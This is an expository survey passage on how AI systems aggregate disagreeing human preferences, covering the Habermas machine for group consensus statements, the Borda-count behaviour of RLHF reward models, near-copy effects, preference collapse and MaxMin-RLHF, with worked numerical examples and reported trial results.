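The participants worked in small groups. For each question, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, every member wrote an opinion. A language model with 70 billion parameters then used these opinions to generate several statements meant to express a consensus. Participants rated the statements for agreement and quality, and the researchers trained a reward model on these ratings.

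The reward model takes one person's opinion and a candidate statement and predicts how much that person would agree, whereas in ordinary RLHF it gives each answer a single score for everybody. A group of five therefore produces five scores for each candidate. A welfare function combines these scores, and the system returns the candidate with the highest combined score. The function is the power mean with $p = 1-\alpha$. It equals the average rule at $\alpha = 0$, and as $\alpha$ increases it penalises inequality more heavily and approaches the minimum rule. The researchers did not consider the maximum rule.

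Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the welfare functions. One likely reason is that all the candidate statements came from the same opinions and the same model, so a statement that did well under one rule usually did well under the others. In an invented example, the candidates are higher taxes on the rich with an exemption for family farms (A), the same taxes without the exemption (B), and a general statement that taxes should be fair (C).

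| Statement | Ann | Ben | Cat | Dev | Eva | Average | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.2 | 4 | 3,600 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5.0 | 2 | 1,764 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 | 3 | 1,200 |

All three rules pick A. But if Eva's score for A were 2 instead of 4, the average rule would pick B, the product rule would pick A, and the minimum rule would pick C. The 2022 result therefore applies to the statements this model wrote for these groups, and the choice of rule could still matter a great deal for a more sharply divided group.

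Participants preferred the system's statements to those of language models that had been given instructions but not the extra training in more than 70 per cent of comparisons. They also preferred them to statements from a version with the same training that skipped the final ranking. They chose the system's statements over the best of the members' own written opinions more than 65 per cent of the time, but this is a weak test because the members had been stating their own views, not looking for a compromise.

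The researchers also secretly left some members' opinions out of the input. Those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement than members whose opinions the model had read. The statements evidently reflected the opinions in the input and were not just generalities that anyone would accept. The finding is also a reason for caution about using such a statement to represent people who took no part.

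### Ranked votes instead of averaged scores

Many of the same researchers then built a successor, the Habermas machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

The machine still writes candidate statements, sixteen at a time, and predicts how much each member will agree with each one. But it then ranks the statements for each member by predicted agreement and combines the rankings with a voting rule, the Schulze method.

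*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains the change. A welfare function assumes that the strength of one person's preference can be weighed against another's, which Tessler and colleagues consider questionable, and it may reward people who overstate how much they like or dislike an option. The machine's predicted scores also lack a common scale, because the researchers fitted the reward model to participants' rankings with the Bradley-Terry formula.

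The Schulze method starts from majority contests between pairs of candidates. Suppose nine people vote on X, Y and Z. Four rank them X, Y, Z, three rank them Z, X, Y, and two rank them Y, Z, X. X beats Y by 7 votes to 2, Y beats Z by 6 to 3, and Z beats X by 5 to 4, so each candidate loses to another. The method then compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the lowest winning vote count in it. The chain from X through Y to Z has a strength of 6, while Z's strongest chain to X is its direct victory, with a strength of 5. X therefore ranks above Z despite losing to it directly, and since X also ranks above Y, X wins. If one candidate beats every other in direct contests (a Condorcet winner), the method always picks that candidate.

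The researchers chose the Schulze method because it is independent of clones, meaning that identical or nearly identical candidates do not split the vote. This matters because a language model often writes the same statement several times in slightly different words. Suppose three of five members like a compromise that comes in three versions, and each of the three prefers a different version. If only first choices counted, each version would get one vote, and a rival statement with two votes would win. Under the Schulze method, the three versions would not split the vote.

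The change has the usual drawback of relying on rankings alone, which is that it ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the tax example, Ann, Ben and Cat all prefer B to A and to C, so B beats each by three votes to two and the Schulze method picks it. But Dev and Eva like B least, and Ann, Ben and Cat each score A only one point lower than B.

### The trial

The training and tests involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. They usually worked in groups of five and worked through three questions in about an hour, without talking to one another directly. For each question they wrote their opinions, then ranked several statements that had won the machine's simulated election. The Schulze method picked the group's favourite from these real rankings. Members then wrote criticisms of it, the machine produced revised statements, and the group voted again.

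Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. The mediators were not professionals, and these groups had no round of criticism, so the result does not show how the full procedure would compare with an experienced human mediator.

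The researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The simulated election, which predicts each member's view and counts the votes, contributed most to the statements' popularity, more than the extra training for the model that wrote them.

Criticism also helped. Across three sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. To test whether this was only because they had put more work into it, the researchers ran another experiment in which 245 people all wrote criticisms and then compared statements generated with and without them. People ranked the statements generated with the criticisms higher.

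The groups also became less divided. On average, the gap between the share of members on one side of a question and the share on the other grew by about eight percentage points. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, the gap did not change. Views also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than from the machine.

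Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The participants discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, and the gap grew by a similar amount. They found some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but opinion on Brexit did not move.

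### Minority views in the revised statements

In this trial, the minority was whichever side of the question, for or against, had fewer group members. Tessler and colleagues estimated how far each group statement leaned towards that side. They used a model that converts a text into a list of 768 numbers, and drew a line between the numbers for a plain "yes" to the question and those for a plain "no". This gave every opinion and statement a position on the line. A minority weight of 0.29 means, roughly, that the statement lay 29 per cent of the way from the majority's opinions to the minority's.

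Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The voting rule was the same in both rounds, so the increase most likely comes from the criticisms. Members of the minority objected that the first statement leaned towards the majority, and the machine revised it to address their objections. Participants generally preferred the revised statements, so the majority cannot have objected much to the change.

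The measure is rough, because positions on the line accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in how strongly participants said they agreed or disagreed with the proposal. The measure also averages over many groups, so the machine may have ignored the minority in some of them. Independent judges who compared the machine's first statements with those of the human mediators thought the machine captured the majority's view better, but saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly.

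The members' own opinions moved the other way, shifting on average towards the majority. The majority side gained members in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority side in 20 to 26 per cent. A minority can thus gain influence over the wording while losing supporters. The researchers found no evidence that people shifted because they had read more statements on the majority's side.

### Bland wording and majority power

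A statement that everyone accepts may say very little, as C does in the tax example. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar complaint that the Borda count can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. This was not a serious problem in the 2024 trial, since the independent judges found the machine's statements more informative than the human mediators'. But the groups in that trial had five members, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that in large groups a system that aims for approval might produce short, bland statements.

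They suggest splitting large groups up. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. However, the proposal represents scattered minorities poorly. If one resident in ten holds a view and each table has one of them, the view is outvoted nine to one at every table and may never reach the second level.

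Evidence on large groups is less encouraging for minorities than the trial was. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. It also asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Every language model it tested wrote summaries that represented those who answered yes less well than the rest. These were ordinary summaries, with no predicted votes or rounds of criticism, so the result doesn't directly contradict the findings about the Habermas machine, but it shows what can happen at the scale the machine's designers hope to reach.

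In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out that the voting rule, the Schulze method, readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. Minorities had influence on average in the trial, but this doesn't guarantee it for any particular group. Even the method's independence of clones, which makes a set of interchangeable statements count for no more than one, can work against a minority. If a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins.

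Chooi and colleagues propose using the proportional veto core, a guarantee that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition with a share $t$ of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than a share $1-t$ of the alternatives to that statement. In the tax example, Dev and Eva are 40 per cent of the group, so they need to prefer more than 60 per cent of the statements to B to block it. They both prefer two of the three, or 67 per cent. Everyone prefers A to C, so the whole group can block C, leaving only A. With five members and sixteen candidates, each member alone could block the three they like least. Together they would block at most 15, so at least one candidate would remain.

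To see how much this matters in practice, Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 voters with different backgrounds and rank 100 statements on each of six political topics. Each voting rule saw only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The researchers then calculated by how much the strongest objection to the chosen statement exceeded the threshold for a veto, where zero means that no coalition could block it. The figures for abortion were:

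| Way of choosing | Average excess |
|---|---|
| Rule that respects the veto core | 0.0008 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 |
| Most first choices | 0.0865 |

The Schulze method did much worse than the rule built for the purpose, but its average excess was only about one percentage point, so its theoretical flaw had little effect among these simulated voters. The average excess was much larger when the voters were all conservatives and a language model wrote the statement itself with no election. On abortion, it was 0.28 when the model knew only the topic and 0.11 when it had a description of each sampled voter. These results agree with the 2024 trial's finding that the simulated election matters most.

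The Habermas machine's design does not depend on the Schulze method. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that a designer could replace it with a voting rule that gives minorities more weight, and the veto core would be one way to do this.

Other critics doubt that agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues had replied to a similar worry in 2024. They wrote that a group statement can record a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process without sharing every opinion in it. The reply is reasonable, but it makes high approval harder to interpret, because people who approve of a statement may agree with it or may only think it describes their disagreement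 fairly.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, suggests a way to tell shared understanding from surface agreement. People rate the arguments on an issue and rank the policies, and the test checks whether pairs who are close on the arguments are also close on the policies. Two people can do well on this test while disagreeing about what to do. Flechtner applied it to 1,980 discussions among language models, which were polite and well argued but began with only about a third of the diversity of human assemblies. Because those discussions had no human members, they provide little evidence about a machine that mediates between people. The test would suit the Habermas machine well, since the 2024 trial measured approval and changes of opinion but not whether members understood one another's reasons.

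A further follow-up, *Habermolt* (2026), proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because participants otherwise have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, however fast the mediator is. Predicting each person's views accurately would then matter even more, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that predictions may be worse for people from underrepresented groups or those who find it hard to put their views into words. They suggest showing participants the predictions about them during the deliberation, so that they can correct mistakes before the votes are counted.

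## One reward model for everyone: the voting rule inside ordinary RLHF

Unlike the Habermas machine, ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons. When annotators disagree, fitting that model determines how much each preference counts, so it is already an aggregation rule. In the simplest case, that rule is the Borda count rather than the maximum or average of people's scores.

### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

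Take one prompt with $m$ possible answers, and suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and let $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ be the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose also that the reward model is unrestricted, so it can give each answer any score at all. Training then looks for the scores $r$ that minimise

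$$-\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\, \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For the score $r(y)$ this condition works out as

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

The left side is the sum of the model's predicted win rates for $y$ against the other answers, and the right side is the sum of the actual win rates, which equals $m-1$ times the Borda score of $y$. Adding ½ to both sides, as if each answer tied with itself, turns the left side into $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$, with the sum taken over all $m$ answers. This function is the same for every answer and always increases with $t$, so one answer has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

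Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and the result about rankings to a 2009 paper by Anderson and others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their version includes a small penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite without changing their order.

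### The compromise beats the majority's favourite

Suppose six of ten annotators rank three answers X, Z, Y from best to worst, and the other four rank them Z, Y, X. Each annotator always picks the answer they rank higher. X beats both Z and Y by six votes to four, and Z beats Y by ten to zero. The Borda scores are 0.6 for X, 0.7 for Z and 0.2 for Y, so the reward model ranks Z first, even though most annotators prefer X to Z.

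Solving the equations gives fitted scores of about 1.55 for Z, 1.24 for X and 0 for Y. The model's predictions then compare with the actual votes as follows:

| Comparison | Actual share | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X over Z | 60% | 42% |
| X over Y | 60% | 78% |
| Z over Y | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong, and the model predicts the wrong winner between X and Z. But each answer's predicted total matches its actual total. For example, the two figures for X add up to 120 in both columns.

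The minority of four get their favourite answer instead of the one they like least. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the Borda count favouring broad acceptability over narrower majority support. But the Borda count doesn't protect minorities in general. Without Z, X would beat Y by six to four, because with two answers the Borda count is a majority vote.

This rule can pick a different answer from the maximum and the average. Suppose the six score X, Z and Y at 10, 4 and 3, and the four score them at 3, 5 and 4. The average rule picks X, with 7.2 against 4.4 for Z and 3.4 for Y. The maximum rule also picks X, because the six score it at 10. The reward model still picks Z, because the annotators' choices reveal only the order of their scores. In this example the majority agrees with the average on every pair, while the Borda count disagrees with both by ranking Z above X. Siththaranjan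 and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

They also give a formula showing that the Borda count is the average rule with each user's score for an answer replaced by its percentile among that user's scores. The six users place X at 1, Z at ½ and Y at 0, while the four place Z at 1, Y at ½ and X at 0. Averaging these numbers gives 0.6 for X, 0.7 for Z and 0.2 for Y, as before. The results can differ from the average rule's because percentiles leave out how strongly users feel. A user who would be devastated by an answer and a user who mildly dislikes it both place it at 0 if it is their last choice.

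The two rules sometimes agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores rank answers by their average if people's deviations from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer. This assumption is plausible when the deviations are careless mistakes, but much less plausible when an answer matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. No method that uses only comparisons can find the answer with the best average in every case, though researchers have measured the worst possible loss, called distortion, and proposed alternatives such as Nash learning from human feedback.

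The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the six pretend to like Z least, its score falls to 0.4, Y's rises to 0.5, and X wins with 0.6.

### The financial-aid chatbot and hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced an example of how this can harm a minority. A company builds a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college, and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a government aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer answers about something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while low-income students lose information they need to plan how to pay for college.

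Suppose that 80 per cent of users have high incomes, and that mentioning the grant makes the answer 1 point worse for each of them but 20 points better for each low-income student. Mentioning it raises the average by 3.2 points, but it wins only 20 per cent of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it lower. With these numbers, the average rule would favour mentioning the grant if more than about 5 per cent of users had low incomes, whereas a Borda count between two answers would require more than half.

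The paper calls the students' income hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. If students wrote in their prompts that their families could not afford the fees, the reward model could learn to favour the grant for those prompts and something else for others. Other hidden context includes the annotator's mood, random error, and the standard the annotator was told to apply.

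Siththaranjan and colleagues tested that last kind on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had picked the more helpful answer in half of its pairs and the less harmful answer in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then gave them pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7 per cent of cases, and the one trained only on helpfulness did so in 52.4 per cent. The combined model, a compromise between the two standards, did so in 25.1 per cent.

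Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people, or standards, disagree about the answer. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its predicted range, the better of their two versions scored the harmful answer higher in only 13.4 per cent of cases. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, about the same as without this cautious scoring and slightly below the ordinary combined model's 68.2 per cent.

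This is close to the minimum rule, since it scores an answer by nearly the worst view of it. It might not help the low-income students. The answer without the grant is bad for them, but the model can detect a low score only if their annotators are numerous enough and their choices distinctive enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving great weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous when those preferences are harmful.

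### Majority labels change the winner

A developer with several judgments of the same pair may reduce them to one label by majority vote before training. Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems do this and treat minority votes as noise.

In the example, the labels become "X over Z", "X over Y" and "Z over Y". X now wins both of its comparisons, Z wins one and Y none, so the reward model puts X first. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that an unrestricted fit to majority labels always ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. Z had ranked first because of its unanimous win over Y, but the labels don't record that this win was larger than X's narrow win over Z.

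A step that looks like data cleaning has therefore given the four annotators their least favourite answer instead of their favourite. Xiao and colleagues recommend the step because it always ranks the Condorcet winner first, if there is one. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the developer wants to respect majorities or find answers that few people object to.

### Near-copies change it too

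The Borda score also depends on which other answers are in the comparison. Suppose the developer adds a copy of X with a spelling mistake, which everyone ranks just below X.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Z | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Copy of X | – | 0.40 |
| Y | 0.20 | 0.27 |

X easily beats its own copy, while Z loses to both versions of X. X now wins, although nobody's opinion of X, Y or Z has changed. The effect is weaker for paraphrases that annotators can't tell apart. If they split evenly between versions of X, X needs three extra copies to move ahead of Z. Copies can also help the minority's side. A flawed copy of Y would raise Z's score to 0.8, since everyone prefers Z to both versions of Y.

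Language models often write near-copies of the same answer, so the number of versions annotators see depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the outputs.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard method is sensitive to near-copies of answers and show the effect in a small experiment. They had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. A reward model trained on the original answers scored romantic descriptions highest. When the researchers added near-copies to the data, descriptions of art scored highest.

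Their remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. Each answer becomes a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and its weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer. For three answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1) leaves the first two at about 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer and its near-copy share the remaining 0.42, only slightly more than the third answer had alone. With these weights, the scores for the three topics in the Paris experiment were roughly the same with and without the copies.

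The guarantee assumes that people are nearly indifferent between an answer and its near-copy, but they are not when the copy has a spelling mistake. If X and its flawed copy each had half the weight of an ordinary answer, X would still come out just ahead of Z. The method also requires the developer to decide when two texts count as similar. Procaccia and colleagues say that their experiment, which used invented annotators, does not show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

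### The defence from one labeller per pair

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well if it can pass over a Condorcet winner. They answer that developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair of answers. Every recorded vote is then 1–0, so an answer's Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and an answer that wins all of them must come first. On such data, the Borda count and the Copeland rule are the same, and RLHF finds the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

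The proof requires exactly one judgment for every pair of answers to the prompt, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. It allows the judgments to form a cycle, in which case there may be no Condorcet winner. Any winner the reward model does find is the winner among the recorded labels, which may not be the population's. If a randomly chosen annotator judges each pair in the example, X wins both its contests 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, of the time. Z wins both of its contests 40 per cent of the time, and the judgments form a cycle in the remaining 24 per cent of cases. X, the population's Condorcet winner, therefore comes first less often than Z.

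If a single labeller ranks all the answers to a prompt consistently, the recorded winner is that person's favourite. Across thousands of similar prompts, however, the training data will include labellers of both kinds, and X will beat Z in about 60 per cent of cases. If the reward model cannot distinguish those prompts, it will again fit the percentages, which produces something like the Borda count.

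Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labelling, and warn that it may disappear if developers start collecting several judgments per pair. The behaviour also would not help the minority in the example, for whom the Condorcet winner is the worst of the three answers.

### When the reward model overrules everyone

If everyone prefers one answer to another, an unrestricted reward model at least ranks the preferred answer higher, because it has the higher Borda score. Real reward models are restricted. They must score answers that no annotator has seen, so they calculate every score from an answer's features with one shared set of parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less.

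They study linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. In a version of their example, each answer has two features. Sixty per cent of annotators score an answer by the sum of its features, and the other 40 per cent score it by the negative of its first feature.

| Answer | Features | The 60% | The 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
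| B | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

(The full example also contains near-copies of A and B.) Everyone prefers C′ to C, yet the fitted model scores C′ lower.

The annotators split 60 to 40 on each pair among A, B and C, which the model fits best by spacing the three answers evenly. The first feature, with values of 2, 1 and 0, already spaces them this way, so the second gets almost no weight. To rank C′ above C, the model would have to give the second feature more than half the weight of the first, which would worsen the fit for all the larger differences. C and C′ are so close together that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the training loss.

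*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget. Where annotators disagree, a large gap in score between two answers produces a high loss whichever answer scores higher, because some annotators preferred the other. The model therefore learns only modest gaps, and it allocates them to the comparisons that are most frequent or that involve the most different answers.

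The paper also shows that unanimity can fail with more flexible models, such as when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width. For linear models, choosing data in which the compared answers differ in every direction equally often and by the same amount can restore unanimity. This condition is idealised, but it again makes the selection of comparisons part of the aggregation rule.

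Ge and colleagues prove that any linear method that uses only the majority's verdict on each pair must also sometimes violate unanimity. Their own method fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that a linear model can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm, which produced fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry model but did not remove them all.

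These theorems show what can happen but give little indication of how often it does. Large groups are rarely unanimous, and developers often train the features along with the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A reward model could then score an answer higher than another that is better by every principle.

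### From a small lead to near-exclusive use

A reward model's ranking does not by itself determine how often a chatbot gives each answer. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a prompt with two answers, one preferred by 51 per cent of people and the other by 49 per cent. An accurate reward model scores the first answer higher by $\log(51/49)$, or 0.04 points. Without the KL penalty, the policy would learn to give the first answer every time.

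With the penalty, the trained policy's odds between the two answers are the starting model's odds multiplied by $e^{0.04/\lambda}$. The table shows how often the trained policy chooses the majority's answer over the other one.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Starting share 10% | Starting share 50% | Starting share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 51% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| 0.01 | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |

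The policy matches people's preferences only in the top middle cell. A strong penalty preserves the starting model's bias, whichever answer it favours. A weak penalty turns a two-point lead into near-exclusive use of one answer, and Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. This collapse can happen even with a perfect reward model, so it is a separate problem from the impossibility result behind MaxMin-RLHF, which concerns what a single reward model can represent.

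A starting model rarely gives two answers close to equal odds. When the researchers drew random pairs of answers from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one answer was usually far more likely than the other. They suspect that length is one reason, since the probability of a longer text is a product of more probabilities and so tends to be much lower.

Training makes the answer with the highest reward more likely, even if it isn't the majority's favourite. In the example with X, Y and Z, that answer is Z, which leads by 0.3 points. If X and Z start out equally likely, the policy picks Z over X 58 per cent of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and about 95 per cent with $\lambda = 0.1$. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, write that training usually concentrates the model's behaviour around a "majoritarian compromise". They propose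 learning several reward models instead, so that the share of models that score one answer above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. In the example, six in ten reward models could rank the answers X, Z, Y and the rest Z, Y, X, which would preserve the disagreement that a single model loses.

Xiao and colleagues keep the single reward model but replace the penalty with a term that rewards variety in the policy's answers without tying them to the starting model. The best policy then gives each answer with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, or 51 to 49 in the two-answer case. The plain version made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish, because it also encouraged variety among meaningless strings of words. A second version applies the new term only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. It reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model by 29 per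 cent for Llama-2-7B and by 41 per cent for OPT-1.3B.

Matching gives a minority only limited help, because the policy's answers do not depend on which user is asking. If 80 per cent of users prefer one answer and the policy gives it 80 per cent of the time, users in the minority get the answer they prefer one time in five instead of never. However, users in the majority do not get theirs one time in five, so the share of all conversations in which users get their preferred answer falls from 80 to 68 per cent.

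## Raising the worst-off group: MaxMin-RLHF

A single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons does not record who disagreed with whom. A developer can instead fit a separate reward model for each group of users and train the chatbot to serve the worst-off group better. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed this method in *MaxMin-RLHF*, bringing the minimum rule into the training of language models. DeepMind's consensus system had used rules close to the minimum two years earlier, but only to choose among finished statements.

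### What pooling costs a distinct group

Chakraborty and colleagues first prove that a single reward model must misrepresent some group if the groups' preferences differ. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators belong to a majority in which nine people in ten prefer answer A to answer B, while only two in ten of the remaining annotators do. In the pooled data, A wins 76 per cent of comparisons, which is 14 percentage points from the majority's figure and 56 points from the minority's. If the minority shrinks to 10 per cent of annotators, the pooled figure rises to 83 per cent, 63 points from the minority's.

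With two groups, this distance always equals $\varepsilon(1-s)$, where $s$ is the group's share of the annotators and $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the groups, here 0.7. With more groups, $\varepsilon$ measures how much further the group lies from some other group than anyone else does. The proof assumes a linear reward model. If $\theta$ is the vector of feature weights that fits the pooled data and $\theta_g$ the vector that fits group $g$ alone, then

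$$\|\theta - \theta_g\| \ge \frac{\varepsilon(1-s)}{4D},$$

where $D$ is an upper limit on the length of an answer's feature vector.

This mismatch carries over to the trained policy. The alignment gap compares the best policy for group $g$ with the policy trained on the pooled reward, and judges both by the group's own reward minus the KL penalty. It satisfies

$$\text{gap} \ge \frac{C}{\lambda^2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon(1-s)}{D}\right)^2,$$

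where $C$ depends on the features and on how small the policy's probabilities can get. (The printed theorem leaves $\varepsilon(1-s)$ unsquared, but the proof squares the mismatch. Both versions rise and fall together.) The guaranteed gap therefore grows as the group becomes more distinct, as it becomes smaller and as the KL penalty becomes weaker.

A small group's size has little effect on the bound. Shrinking the group from 10 per cent to 1 per cent of annotators raises $1-s$ only from 0.90 to 0.99, so its distinctness matters far more. The bound also compares the shared policy with one made for each group alone. If two groups want different things, any shared policy, including one trained with the minimum rule, falls short of that standard for at least one of them. The theorem is a good reason to keep track of groups, but it doesn't provide a way to weigh them against each other.

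### Training for whichever group scores lowest

The method first sorts the annotators into a fixed number of clusters, using only their choices. Each cluster has its own reward model. The sorting uses expectation-maximisation, a general technique for finding hidden categories, which here alternates between two steps. The first step assigns each annotator to the cluster whose reward model makes that annotator's choices most probable. Suppose someone has made three choices, to which one reward model gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and another gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The products are about 0.34 and 0.06, so this person joins the first model's cluster. The second step refits each reward model to its own cluster's comparisons with the usual RLHF loss. The algorithm repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.

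The developer then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_g(x,y)\right] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right),$$

where $r_g$ is the reward model of group $g$. At each step, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward under the current policy, finds the group with the lowest one and updates the policy for that group's reward alone. Once that group has caught up, another may take its place.

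MaxMin-RLHF takes the minimum of the groups' averages over all prompts, so a group can do badly on one prompt and make up for it on another, much as Masthoff's viewers could over a whole programme.

A harder problem is telling which group is worst off, because the annotators' choices don't determine each reward model's zero point. Adding 5 to every score from one group's model would fit that group's choices equally well, but it could change which group has the lowest score. Comparing the groups therefore requires a convention for aligning the models' scores, and the choice of convention may change which group the training focuses on.

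### Film reviews and expert answers

In the first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. A simulated majority of 80 per cent preferred the more positive of two texts, as judged by a sentiment classifier, and a minority of 20 per cent preferred the shorter one. Ordinary RLHF with one reward model produced very positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the two groups' preferences hardly conflict. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary RLHF can neglect a minority even when serving it would make the majority only slightly worse off.

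The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following a different instruction for each group. In the first pair, one group wanted answers that a primary-school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The second pair differed over whether answers should be concise or very informative, and the third over whether they should be friendly and witty or unfriendly.

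For the pupil and PhD groups, the researchers varied the ratio of majority to minority users and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the loss in accuracy on the minority's choices occurs by the time the ratio reaches 2:1. From there on, the reward model predicts those choices less accurately than a coin toss would.

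The researchers then trained chatbots and had GPT-4 judge, from each group's point of view, how often the chatbots' answers beat those of the original Tulu2-7B. Each cell shows the majority's win rate, then the minority's.

| Training | Pupil / PhD | Concise / informative | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
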